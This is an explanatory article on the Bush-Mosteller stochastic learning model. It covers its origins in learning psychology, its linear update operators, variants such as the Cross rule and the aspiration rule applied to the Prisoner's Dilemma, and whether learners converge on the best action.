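# The Bush-Mosteller stochastic learning model

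## What is the Bush-Mosteller model, and what was it built for?

The Bush-Mosteller model is a mathematical description of how an animal or a person learns from success and failure. Robert Bush, a physicist by training, and the statistician Frederick Mosteller published it in 1951. For example, a rat at the fork of a T-shaped maze might have a 0.5 probability of going left. If it goes left and finds food, that probability might rise to 0.6 for the next trial. If it finds the left arm empty, the probability stays at 0.5 or falls, depending on the version of the model. The process repeats on each trial, starting from the latest probability.

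That number is the *choice probability*, the chance that the learner takes a given action on the next trial. The basic model stores nothing else. After each outcome, a linear function called the *operator* for that outcome turns the old choice probability into the new one, and a *learning rate* between 0 and 1 sets how far it moves. In the example the learning rate is 0.2, because the probability moved a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1. The model is stochastic, meaning that chance enters at every trial, so it gives the probability of the rat's next turn but doesn't determine which way the rat goes.

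Bush and Mosteller wanted to describe the records of learning experiments trial by trial. Economists and game theorists later used the model to represent players who know neither the payoffs of a game nor their opponents.

### The law of effect

The idea that success makes an action more likely is much older than the model. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike experimented on animals at the end of the nineteenth century and summarized the results as a *law of effect*. Thorndike wrote in *Animal Intelligence* (1911) that a response that brings satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation where it occurred, and so is more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change.

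Thorndike defined satisfaction by an animal's behavior, not its feelings. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal "does nothing to avoid" and often acts to attain or preserve. An experimenter can therefore tell whether food satisfies a hungry rat by watching the rat. But the law doesn't specify what will satisfy a given animal, and Thorndike conceded that only observation could settle this with any precision.

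He also conceded that the law allowed only "rough and general" prediction. More precise prediction depended on other conditions, including how often the animal had already made the response and how soon the satisfaction followed. He imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. A cat would learn prompt escape fastest in the one-second box and would almost certainly never learn it in the five-hundred-second box. But because the law has no numbers in it, it can't be used to predict how much slower the cat would learn with a delay of five seconds than with one.

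Thorndike was also a strict determinist, who held that an animal always responds the same way to the same situation unless the animal itself has changed. On that view, if a rat goes left on six trials out of ten, a researcher has to look for the hidden causes that made its response vary. Bush and Mosteller instead modeled the probability that the rat goes left.

### Why psychologists wanted probabilities

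Another American psychologist, Clark Hull, made the most ambitious attempt before 1950 to quantify learning, in a system of axioms published in 1943. Its central quantity was *habit strength*, an unobservable measure of how well the learner has connected a response with a situation. Each rewarded trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the current habit strength and its maximum, so learning is fast at first and then slows.

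Habit strength alone does not predict what the learner will do. William Estes, in the encyclopedia article *Mathematical Learning Theory*, gives the example of a student who is relaxed when studying at home but anxious when tested in a classroom. Hull's theory first reduces the habit strength to allow for the change of place, then multiplies it by a term for motivation. Hull also assumed a random "oscillation" between habit and behaviour, which Butler (1961), in *Psychology and Mathematics*, considers the first use of probability in a theory of learning. By then, Butler notes, the system had too many constants for rigorous prediction.

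Experiments did little to constrain such theories. Atkinson and Calfee (1963), in a paper also titled *Mathematical Learning Theory*, recall that researchers kept designing crucial tests between rival accounts, and that defenders of the losing account kept reinterpreting it to fit the results. In *Estes' Statistical Learning Theory*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1992) is harsher about Hull, writing that nobody could derive a nontrivial new prediction from his equations. These critics were mostly people who had built or used the replacement, and Suppes had worked closely with Estes. But Hull's theory did place several unobservable quantities between the food and the turn in the maze, and adjusting one of them could accommodate almost any result.

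The remedy was to drop the intermediate quantities and model the probability of the response itself, which can be estimated directly from data. If 100 similar rats run the maze and 63 of them go left on the tenth trial, the estimated probability of going left on that trial is 0.63. Bush and Mosteller kept the shape of Hull's growth law, in which each success closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, but applied it to choice probability instead of habit strength. The *International Encyclopedia of Statistics* article *Models, Mathematical* points out that the mathematics is the same whether behaviour is inherently random, too complex to trace, or disturbed by factors the experimenter failed to control, so the approach did not commit anyone to the first view.

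Estes had developed a similar theory a year earlier in a different way. He began his 1950 paper in *Psychological Review* by remarking that experiments on conditioning had become orderly enough to support exact quantitative predictions. He then proposed a mechanism called *stimulus sampling*, in which the learner's surroundings consist of many small elements, each tied to one response, and the learner notices only a random sample of them on any trial. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Remembering William K. Estes*, compares the role of random sampling in this theory to that of random variation in Darwin's theory of evolution.

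An example shows how close the two theories are. Suppose the maze has 100 elements, 50 of them favour turning left, and the rat notices 20 on one trial. It goes left and finds food, and all 20 now favour turning left. About 10 of them already did, so the total rises from 50 to about 60 and the probability of going left rises from 0.5 to about 0.6. The Bush-Mosteller operator produced the same step above with a learning rate of 0.2. In Estes's theory, that rate is the share of the surroundings that the rat notices on one trial. The match holds when there are many elements. With only a few, Estes explains, his theory predicts jumps between states, which suit some human learning better than a gradual climb does. Bush and Mosteller's version assumes no mechanism, so it is more general, and its learning rate is just a number to estimate from the data.

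### The three founding works

Mosteller had been in Harvard's Department of Social Relations since 1946. Fienberg, Hoaglin and Tanur (2013) write in the memoir *Frederick Mosteller* that Bush joined the department in 1949 and that the two men found they were both interested in the mathematics of learning.

Bush and Mosteller introduced the linear rule in their first paper on the model, *A Mathematical Model for Simple Learning* (*Psychological Review*, 1951). Coufal (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model for Simple Learning*, restates its argument for a rat that has learned to run down a straight alley for food and now finds the food gone. On each trial the rat either completes the run within the allotted time or does not, and each time it finds no food, the probability of a run on the next trial falls. One parameter measures how strongly an event encourages the response, and another measures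 how strongly it discourages it. Bush and Mosteller also derived the average time before a rat leaves the starting box and the rate at which an animal presses the bar in a Skinner box, a cage that delivers food when the animal presses. Laboratories were already recording both. A companion paper of the same year covered how learning in one situation carries over to similar ones.

The second founding work, *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (Bush and Mosteller, 1953), is statistical. It generalised the rule so that each class of events has its own operator, and addressed two problems that any user of the model meets. The first is that rats that start out identical come to differ. Some find food early and others do not, so their choice probabilities spread out after a few trials. The paper gives formulas for the mean and variance of these probabilities, along with simpler bounds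 because the formulas are often tedious to use. The second problem is how to estimate the learning rates from a record of choices. Bush and Mosteller found no general solution, but they worked out special cases, including one in which the order of two kinds of event makes no difference, as happens when one of them leaves the choice probability unchanged. There they used maximum likelihood, which means picking the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. They applied the methods to people learning words, dogs learning to avoid a penalty, rats in a T-maze and people choosing repeatedly between two options.

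Two years later, Bush and Mosteller (1955) published *Stochastic Models for Learning*, with eight chapters on the mathematics and seven on applications, including free recall of words, avoidance training, imitation and runway experiments. One chapter, on stimulus sampling, connects the model with Estes's ideas. Another develops what the book calls the equal alpha condition. Atkinson and Calfee explain that when a maze's two arms are alike, the symmetry justifies giving both responses the same learning rate, which makes the estimation much easier. Fienberg and colleagues credit the book with opening the new field of mathematical psychology.

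Bush and Mosteller offered the model as "a possible probabilistic framework" for analysing data from experiments on animals and people. They counted any systematic change in behaviour as learning, "whether or not the change is adaptive", in a passage from their book that Suppes and Atkinson (1959) quote in *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Situations*. By this definition, a rat that settles on the arm with less food has still learned.

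Merrill Flood, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, suggested treating the numbers in the operators as physical constants of the organism, like its mass. In *On Stochastic Learning Theory* (1952), he sketched a test in which experimenters would estimate the constants for a rat and for a man on the same apparatus, then use them to predict how much each would win when the two played a game together. He admitted that a bad fit would show only that these observations, interpreted in this way, did not support the theory.

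### What the learner does not have

The model calculates the choice probability for the next trial using only the current probability, the learner's action and the outcome that follows. The *International Encyclopedia of Statistics* calls such a process "path independent". Suppose one rat has run a maze 200 times and another has run it twice, and both now go left with probability 0.6. If they have the same learning rate, the model makes the same predictions for both. Finding the left arm empty changes their probabilities by the same amount, even though the first rat has a hundred times as much experience to weigh against one bad trial.

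The choice probability of 0.6 is the rat's tendency to go left, not its estimate of the chance that the left arm holds food. A statistician estimating that chance would count successes and failures, and each new observation would matter less as the count grew. The Bush-Mosteller learner keeps no such count. It has no estimate of how much food either arm holds, and so no beliefs that could be right or wrong. It also has no picture of the maze from which to work out what an untried route might bring.

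In this respect the model stays close to Thorndike. The psychologist Eliot Hearst writes that, for Thorndike, a satisfying outcome stamped in the response automatically, and in people often unconsciously, without the subject coming to "expect" anything. The model leaves out other parts of Thorndike's account. He thought that repetition by itself strengthens a habit, but in the model an unrewarded turn does not make the rat at the fork more likely to turn that way again. The rule also has no separate term for delay, so a delayed reward can be represented only by a smaller learning rate, which the experimenter has to measure again.

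### The vocabulary of games

Game theory, by contrast, was originally meant to recommend behaviour, not to predict it, as Suppes and Atkinson observe. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought it to a wide readership in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Players in game theory know a great deal, typically including the *payoff matrix*, a table of what every player receives for every combination of actions.

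The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) studies learners in a version with the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

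Four letters stand for these payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator (here 4). R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate (3), and P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates against a defector (0). A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The name "punishment" can mislead in a discussion of learning, because whether P acts as one depends on the learner's *aspiration level*, the payoff above which an outcome counts as a success. A payoff of 1 is a success for a player with an aspiration level of 0.5, but not for a player with an aspiration level of 2.

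*Utility* is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. If the payoffs in the table are utilities and the other player cooperates half the time, cooperating has an expected utility of 1.5 (halfway between 3 and 0) and defecting has one of 2.5 (halfway between 4 and 1), so a player who maximises expected utility defects. The Bush-Mosteller learner can't do this calculation because it has neither the payoff matrix nor a belief about the other player.

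A *pure strategy* picks one action with certainty, while a *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability. A rat that goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4 can be described mathematically as playing a mixed strategy. But a player in game theory may choose these probabilities on purpose, for instance to stay unpredictable, whereas the rat's probabilities come from its past rewards.

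A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain expected utility by changing only their own. Some games have one only in mixed strategies, where players choose at random with set probabilities. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, both players must show heads half the time. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player gets 4 instead of 3 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore end up with 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. A Bush-Mosteller player cannot follow this reasoning because it would have to compare the payoff it received with one it did not receive. In the model that Izquierdo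 and colleagues study, each player uses only its own past choices and payoffs.

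## How does the update rule work?

In the 1951 rule, each kind of event, such as going left and finding food, has an encouragement parameter a and a discouragement parameter b, both between 0 and 1. If p is the choice probability before the event, then

new p = p + a(1 − p) − bp.

The rule adds a(1 − p), which is a fraction a of the distance from p up to 1, and subtracts bp, which is a fraction b of the distance from p down to 0. If a rat goes left with probability 0.5, an event with a = 0.2 and b = 0 raises that probability to 0.6, and one with a = 0 and b = 0.2 lowers it to 0.4. Both a and b can be above zero for the same event, as they might be for food at the end of a tiring climb. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.05, the rule adds 0.075 and subtracts 0.025, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

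The new value is always a valid probability. It is a when p is 0, 1 − b when p is 1, and between these two for any other p.

### The slope and the limit point

Collecting the terms gives new p = a + (1 − a − b)p, which is a straight line. Another way to write this line makes repeated events easier to follow:

new p = αp + (1 − α)λ, where α = 1 − a − b and λ = a/(a + b).

The two forms agree because 1 − α equals a + b, and (a + b)λ equals a. The number α is the *slope* of the line, and 1 − α is the learning rate. The number λ is the *limit point*, the one choice probability that the event leaves unchanged. If a and b are both 0, the event has no effect, and the operator is the *identity operator*.

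For the tiring climb, α is 0.8 and the limit point λ is 0.75, so the new probability is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the old probability and 20% on 0.75. The same event therefore raises one rat's probability from 0.5 to 0.55 and lowers another's from 0.95 to 0.91. An event can lower the probability unless its limit point is 1.

Subtracting λ from both sides gives new p − λ = α(p − λ). Each event multiplies the distance from the limit point by α, so after n events of the same kind, starting from p₀,

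p = λ + αⁿ(p₀ − λ).

The table shows a rat's response probability approaching λ geometrically over five rewarded trials in two cases, both with a slope of 0.8.

| Rewarded trials | p when λ = 1 | Distance from 1 | p when λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.256 | 0.622 |
| 4 | 0.795 | 0.205 | 0.648 |
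| 5 | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.668 |

Each time a rat is rewarded for turning left, the update rule moves its probability of turning left, p, a fixed fraction of the way toward a limit, λ. If that fraction is 0.2, the distance between p and λ halves about every three trials but never reaches zero. When p starts at 0.5 and λ is 1, the first reward adds 0.1 to p and the fifth adds only 0.04. After five rewards in a row, the rat still has about one chance in six of turning right.

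If a and b add up to more than 1, the slope is negative and the learner overshoots the limit point. With both at 0.8, the limit point is 0.5, and a rat with a response probability of 0.9 drops to 0.26. Game theorists' versions exclude this case by keeping the learning rate between 0 and 1.

### When the order of events matters

Most experiments involve more than one kind of event. Suppose going left and finding food has a limit point of 1, going left and finding nothing has a limit point of 0, and both events have a slope of 0.8. If a rat's probability of going left starts at 0.5 and it finds food, then nothing, the probability goes to 0.6 and then to 0.48. If it finds nothing first and food second, the probability goes to 0.4 and then to 0.52. The results differ because the more recent event counts for more.

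The order of successes and failures makes a large difference over longer runs. Five successes followed by five failures take the rat's choice probability from 0.5 to 0.27, while five failures followed by five successes take it to 0.73. When all the events have the same slope, the choice probability is a weighted average of the starting value and the limit points of past events. With a slope of 0.8, the latest event has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128.

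Mathematicians say that two operators *commute* if applying them in either order gives the same result. For two events with slopes α₁ and α₂ and limit points λ₁ and λ₂, the two orders give results that differ by

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(λ₁ − λ₂).

In the example, this product is 0.2 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.04, the gap between 0.48 and 0.52. The product is zero only if the limit points are equal or one of the slopes is 1, and a slope of 1 makes the operator the identity. One of the special cases that Bush and Mosteller solved in their 1953 paper uses an identity operator. If failure changes nothing, a researcher who knows that a rat found food on the left seven times, and never on the right, doesn't need to know which trials those were to calculate the rat's probability of going left.

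Unequal slopes cause a different difficulty. Suppose that food on the left moves the probability of a left turn a fifth of the way to 1 and that a right turn changes nothing. If every rat in a group is at 0.5, the group will average 0.55 after the next trial. If half the rats are at 0.3 and half at 0.7, the group also averages 0.5 now, but it will average only 0.542 after the next trial. A researcher therefore has to know how spread out the probabilities are to predict the average, and has to know more about the shape of the distribution to predict the spread. This makes the formulas in the 1953 paper tedious. When the slopes are equal, the average on one trial is enough to predict the average on the next, provided that each turn always leads to the same event or to a fixed mixture of events.

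The same pair of operators can produce opposite long-run behaviour, depending on how one of them is selected on each trial. Karlin (1953), in *Some Random Walks Arising in Learning Models I*, studied one operator that moves p towards 1 and another that moves it towards 0. In one case, the upward operator applies with probability p. Whichever turn the rat takes then becomes more likely, as if both arms always held food. If p is exactly 0 or 1 it stays there, so these values are called *absorbing states*. In another case, the upward operator applies with probability 1 − p. Whichever turn the rat takes then becomes less likely, as if both arms always gave a shock, and p moves back towards the middle from either 0 or 1.

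### More than two actions

With two actions, the model needs only one choice probability, because the other is 1 minus that number. With three or more, the learner has a list of probabilities that add up to 1. In the most general linear version, which Flood sets out, each kind of event has a *matrix*, a square table of numbers giving the share of each action's old probability that goes to each action. A maze with four arms requires 12 free numbers for each kind of event, far more than most experiments could estimate.

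Bush and Mosteller reduced the number of parameters with an assumption they called the *combining of classes condition*. Blau (1960) explains the reasoning behind it in *The Combining of Classes Condition in Learning Theory*. The experimenter decides what counts as one response, and that decision has no effect on the animal. In a maze with three arms, one researcher might record "left", "middle" and "right", while another records only "left" and "not left". If the model is sound, both researchers should predict the same probability of going left on the next trial. That prediction also should not depend on how the remaining probability is divided between middle and right.

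Many plausible rules fail this test. Suppose finding food on the left multiplies a rat's probability of choosing the middle arm by 0.9 and the right arm by 0.5, and the probability they lose is added to the left arm. Two rats each go left half the time, but otherwise one always chooses the middle arm and the other the right arm. After finding food on the left, the first goes left with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.75. A researcher who recorded only "left" and "not left" could not have told these rats apart beforehand.

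The condition forces a common slope in two steps. Because the new probability of going left may depend only on the old probability of going left, the middle and right arms must pass the same share of their probability to the left arm. The same holds for every other arm, so each arm has its own straight-line rule, with a slope and a constant. The new probabilities must also add up to 1 wherever the rat starts. If the rat was certain to go left, their sum is the slope for the left arm plus all the constants. If it was certain to take the middle arm, their sum is the slope for the middle arm plus the same constants. Both sums equal 1, so the two slopes are equal. For every action i,

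new pᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α)λᵢ,

where α is the same for all actions and the limit points λᵢ add up to 1. A maze with four arms now needs four numbers for each event instead of 12.

This argument assumed that the rule was linear. Blau reports that Bush, Mosteller and Gerald Thompson later proved the result without that assumption, and he extends their proof to an unlimited number of responses. He starts from the fact that the new probability of any class of responses depends only on its old probability. When two classes merge, their old probabilities add together, and so must their new ones. Therefore, apart from a constant for each class, the rule's output for a probability of 0.3 must equal the sum of its outputs for 0.1 and 0.2. The only bounded functions with this property are straight lines. Blau compares the first step with the economist Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives,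 the requirement that a group's ranking of some options depend only on how its members rank those options.

The proof needs at least three responses. With only two, merging them leaves nothing to predict, so the condition would allow any curve. To use the proof to justify a straight line in a T-maze, a researcher has to assume that one of the two responses could be divided, for example into fast and slow right turns. Dividing responses further also limits overshooting. The slope can be as low as −1 with two responses and −0.5 with three, but it can't be negative with infinitely many, a point Blau credits to the statistician L. J. Savage.

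The condition allows for similarity between actions, which the rule can represent through the limit points. If the left and middle arms look alike, food on the left might also encourage the rat to choose the middle arm. Suppose the rat chooses the left, middle and right arms with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With limit points of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, these probabilities become 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16, so the middle arm loses less than it would if its limit point were 0. The condition does exclude any effect on one arm that depends on how the rat divides its remaining choices among the others.

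Flood suggested a different restriction, that an event should affect all the untaken actions in the same way. He argued that the numbering of the choices is arbitrary and that a learner meeting a situation for the first time has no reason to favour any of them. His symmetry condition leaves three free numbers for each event, however many actions there are. Adding the combining-of-classes condition leaves two, the slope and the limit point of the action taken, because the other actions must share the remaining limit equally.

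### What changes after a failure

*Foundations of Linear Models*, by Estes and Suppes, gives a simple rule for several actions as a set of axioms. When a response is reinforced, its probability changes from p to (1 − θ)p + θ, where θ is the learning rate, and every other probability is multiplied by 1 − θ. If no response is reinforced, the probabilities stay the same. For example, suppose a rat chooses the left, middle and right arms of a maze with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the learning rate is 0.2, finding food in the left arm changes these to 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. The probabilities for the middle and right arms keep their ratio of three to two.

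Under these axioms, an event can reinforce a response that the learner didn't make. Suppose a person guesses which of two lamps will come on. If the left lamp lights up, it can reinforce the guess "left" even when the person guessed "right". But for a rat that sees only the maze arm it entered, reinforcement depends on the rat's choice.

In the *reward-inaction* version, success raises the probability of the action taken and failure leaves every probability as it was. M. F. Norman (1968) calls this the "identity operator or absorbing barrier linear model" and also treats a more general form with a separate learning rate for each action, which would suit rewards of different sizes or delays. For two actions with a common learning rate θ,

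- after a rewarded left turn, p rises to p + θ(1 − p);
- after a rewarded right turn, p falls to (1 − θ)p;
- after an unrewarded turn either way, p stays the same.

The order of rewarded and unrewarded left turns does not affect the final probability of turning left here, but the order of rewards on the two sides does. If that probability starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, a reward on the left followed by one on the right changes it to 0.48, while the reverse order changes it to 0.52.

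In the *reward-penalty* version, failure multiplies the probability of the action taken by 1 − β, where β is the learning rate for failure and may differ from θ. With two actions, the lost probability goes to the other one. With more than two, the model must specify how to divide it among the others. If the rule satisfies both the combining-of-classes condition and Flood's symmetry condition, the actions not taken have equal limit points. Then, if β is 0.2 and a rat chooses the left arm of a three-arm maze with probability 0.5 and the other two with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, finding the left arm empty changes these probabilities to 0.4, 0.34 and 0.26.

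The two versions differ in how failure affects the learner. Under reward-inaction, a rat that goes left a hundred times without finding food is as likely to go left as it was at the start. Under reward-penalty with a learning rate of 0.2, five failures cut the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.16.

Flood also thought that both versions might understate the effect of success. If a rat has a 0.5 chance of going one way and finds food there, its chance of going the same way next time rises only to 0.6. His preferred model includes the principle "don't change on a winner". The operator updates a hidden set of probabilities, but the learner uses them only after a failure and repeats its last action after a success. Under this model, a single switch after a success, even one caused by a clerical error, would make the whole record impossible, so Flood added a small probability of switching.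 He suspected that real switches after success came from learners checking whether the situation had changed or followed a pattern, a kind of search that the simple linear rule does not allow for.

### The Cross rule

The 1951 rule treats a large reward and a small one as two kinds of event, each with its own a and b. Estes and Suppes instead treat reinforcement as all-or-none and let the size of the reward change only the probability of reinforcement. If a small reward reinforces the response half the time, with a learning rate of 0.2, the average effect is the same as a learning rate of 0.1 on every trial. A model of players in a game needs a formula that turns a payoff directly into a change in response probability, and neither approach gives one.

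The economist John Cross supplied a formula in 1973. In the *Cross rule*, every payoff u lies between 0 and 1. If the learner takes an action whose probability is x and receives u, then

- the probability of that action becomes x + θu(1 − x);
- the probability y of each other action becomes (1 − θu)y.

This rule is the linear operator with a = θu and b = 0, so the slope is 1 − θu and the limit point for the chosen action is 1. Doubling the payoff doubles the change in the chosen action's probability. The rule satisfies the combining of classes condition because every action has the same slope after any given payoff. When the only payoffs are 0 and 1, it becomes the reward-inaction rule.

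In *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*, Thomas Norman (2023) uses the Cross rule to model two firms whose software chooses between ways of setting prices. Each firm observes only its own choice and profit. In his basic version θ is 1, so a firm that earns the maximum payoff of 1 becomes certain to repeat its choice after a single round. He then uses a smaller step, proportional to the time between rounds, so that the changes become smooth as the rounds get closer together. Norman also points out that a learner following the rule never tries an action whose probability is zero. That probability stays at zero because an action can gain probability only when the learner takes it.

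The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Dividing them by 4 gives 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.5. After mutual cooperation, the probability of cooperating rises to 0.6875. After mutual defection, the player receives the "punishment" payoff of 0.25, but even this makes defection more likely, and the probability of cooperating falls to 0.4375. A player who cooperates against a defector receives 0, so the probability stays at 0.5. Under this rule, no payoff makes the action that produced it less likely.

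The modeller's choice of scale affects the result. Adding 4 to each original payoff and dividing by 8 also puts all four between 0 and 1. The sucker's payoff is then 0.5, and after a player cooperates against a defector, their probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.625. In expected utility theory, adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change their choices. Under the Cross rule, it changes which outcomes alter the player's probabilities, so where the modeller places zero is a psychological assumption.

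### The aspiration version

Making some payoffs count as punishments requires a dividing line. Izquierdo and colleagues study a version, taken from Michael Macy and Andreas Flache (2002), in which each player has an aspiration level A. The player first converts the payoff into a *stimulus*, s:

s = (payoff − A) / (largest possible distance between a payoff and A).

The stimulus lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative when the payoff falls short of the aspiration level. If p is now the probability of the action just taken and l is the learning rate, then

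- if s is positive, p rises by (1 − p)ls;
- if s is negative, p falls by pl|s|, where |s| is the size of s without its sign.

The rule updates the probability of the action just taken, and the other action gets the remaining probability. The operator's limit point is 1 for a positive stimulus and 0 for a negative one. In both cases its slope is 1 − l|s|, where l is the learning rate and s is the stimulus, so a more extreme payoff moves the probability further.

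Suppose that A is 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The largest possible distance from A is also 2, for payoffs of 4 and 0, so the stimuli for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The table shows the probability of cooperating after one round for a player who starts at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.5, next to the results of the Cross rule.

| Player's action | Other player's action | Payoff | Stimulus | Cooperation, aspiration version | Cooperation, Cross rule |
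|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 | 0.4375 |

After mutual cooperation, each player's probability of cooperating rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, to 0.625. After mutual defection, the probability of defecting falls by the same amount, so the probability of cooperating also rises to 0.625. When only one player defects, both players' probability of cooperating falls to 0.25, because the defector did well by defecting and the cooperator did badly by cooperating.

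The size of each change also depends on the current probability. If both players cooperate with probability 0.9, a round of mutual cooperation raises each probability only to 0.925, but a single one-sided defection lowers both to 0.45. An occasional defection can therefore undo the gains from many rounds of cooperation.

The results depend heavily on the aspiration level, A. If A is 0.5, mutual defection lowers the probability of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.464 instead of raising it. If A is 0, no payoff falls below the aspiration level, and the aspiration version gives the same results as the Cross column. Izquierdo and colleagues describe the Cross rule as the special case in which every stimulus is positive. Their paper keeps A fixed, although Macy and Flache also considered changing aspirations.

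Dividing by the largest distance between a payoff and the aspiration level makes the units irrelevant, so multiplying every payoff and the aspiration level by ten would leave the stimuli unchanged. But the division also makes the effect of one payoff depend on others that the player may never have received. If the temptation payoff rose from 4 to 12, the largest distance would be 10, and the stimulus from mutual cooperation would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The probability of cooperation would then rise to 0.525 instead of 0.625, even for a player who had never defected. The learner is assumed not to know the game's payoffs, so the modeller has to supply this information through the scale. The Cross rule has a similar requirement, because someone must know the highest and lowest payoffs to scale them between 0 and 1.

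Published programs do not always follow these formulas. The software library Axelrod, which simulates players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, includes a Bush-Mosteller player that divides only by the distance between A and the highest payoff, and raises any stimulus below −1 to −1. If A is 3 in the game above, payoffs of 1 and 0 both give a stimulus of −1, whereas the formula of Izquierdo and colleagues gives −0.67 and −1. The player also stores separate numbers for cooperation and defection, updates only the one for the action taken, and then divides each by their sum to get the probabilities. After one round of mutual cooperation with A at 2, the number for cooperation rises to 0.625 but the number for defection stays at 0.5, so the probability of cooperation is 0.625/1.125, or about 0.56. A simulation with this player can differ from the published model even with the same aspiration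 level and learning rate.

The versions differ as follows in what they assume about payoffs.

| Version | What the learner receives | Effect of a bad outcome | Scale of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 operator | One of several kinds of event | Set by a and b, which the researcher estimates | None; each size of reward can have its own a and b |
| Reward-inaction | Success or failure | No change | None |
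| Reward-penalty | Success or failure | The action taken becomes less likely | None |
| Cross rule | A number between 0 and 1 | A payoff of 0 changes nothing, and any higher payoff is a reward | The modeller chooses which payoffs count as 0 and 1 |
| Aspiration version | Any number, compared with A | A payoff below A makes the action taken less likely | Units cancel out, but the modeller must know the payoff furthest from A |

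## Does a single learner end up choosing the best action?

Suppose a rat in a T-maze finds food on 80% of its left turns and 40% of its right turns, and these odds never change. Its best strategy is to turn left every time. Whether a Bush-Mosteller learner ends up doing so depends mainly on how failure affects its choice probabilities. If failure leaves them unchanged, the learner eventually takes only one action, and with a low learning rate that is almost always the better one. If failure makes the action taken less likely, the learner usually goes on choosing both actions indefinitely.

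### The average step under the Cross rule

The *expected motion* is the average change in the choice probabilities over one trial, given their present values. To find it for the Cross rule, let xᵢ be the probability of action i and uᵢ its average payoff. On any trial,

- the learner takes action i with probability xᵢ, and xᵢ then rises by θuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average;
- it takes some other action j with probability xⱼ, and xᵢ then falls by θuⱼxᵢ on average.

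Weighting each change by its probability gives an expected change of

θxᵢuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − θxᵢ × (the sum of xⱼuⱼ over the other actions).

Multiplying out the first term gives θxᵢuᵢ minus θxᵢ × xᵢuᵢ. The second piece is what the sum lacks to cover every action, and the full sum is the learner's present average payoff, ū. So

expected change in xᵢ = θxᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

An action's probability rises on average if its expected reward is above ū and falls if it is below. The best action's expected reward can't be below ū, because ū is an average that includes it. Its probability therefore never falls on average, and it rises whenever the learner still sometimes takes a worse action. For a rat that turns left half the time, ū is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.2, its probability of turning left rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 0.02, on average.

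With more than two actions, a worse action can gain probability faster than the best one for a while. Suppose three actions have average payoffs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the learner takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The learner's average payoff, ū, is then 0.38. With a learning rate of 0.2, the probability of the best action rises by 0.008 on average in the next trial, while that of the second-best rises by 0.013 because the learner takes it three times as often. As the worst action becomes rarer, ū rises above 0.6 and the probability of the second-best action starts to fall.

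Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, asked which rules improve a learner's performance from each period to the next when it has little information. One of their two criteria, monotonicity, requires that the best actions gain probability on average, whatever the payoffs are. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, summarise the result that under a monotone rule, the new probability of an action the learner did not take must fall linearly with the payoff the learner received. The Cross rule meets this condition, since it changes such a probability from y to y − θyu.

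The "best" action here is the one with the highest average payoff, regardless of risk. If one arm always pays 0.25 and the other pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the Cross rule favours neither on average. Oyarzun and Sarin show how a different response to payoffs would change this. If the learner responded to the square root of the payoff, the safe arm would count as 0.5 and the risky one would still average 0.25. The learner would then drift towards the safe arm, as if it were risk-averse.

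### How a learner gets stuck on the worse action

The expected motion describes the average of many learners, and some of them move the wrong way. Suppose food has a payoff of 1 and an empty arm a payoff of 0. Take rats that start with a 0.5 probability of choosing left and learn at a rate of 0.2. After one trial, 40% of them have found food on the left, which raises that probability to 0.6, and 20% have found food on the right, which lowers it to 0.4. These last rats are less likely to visit the better arm than when they started, and finding more food on the right would make them less likely still.

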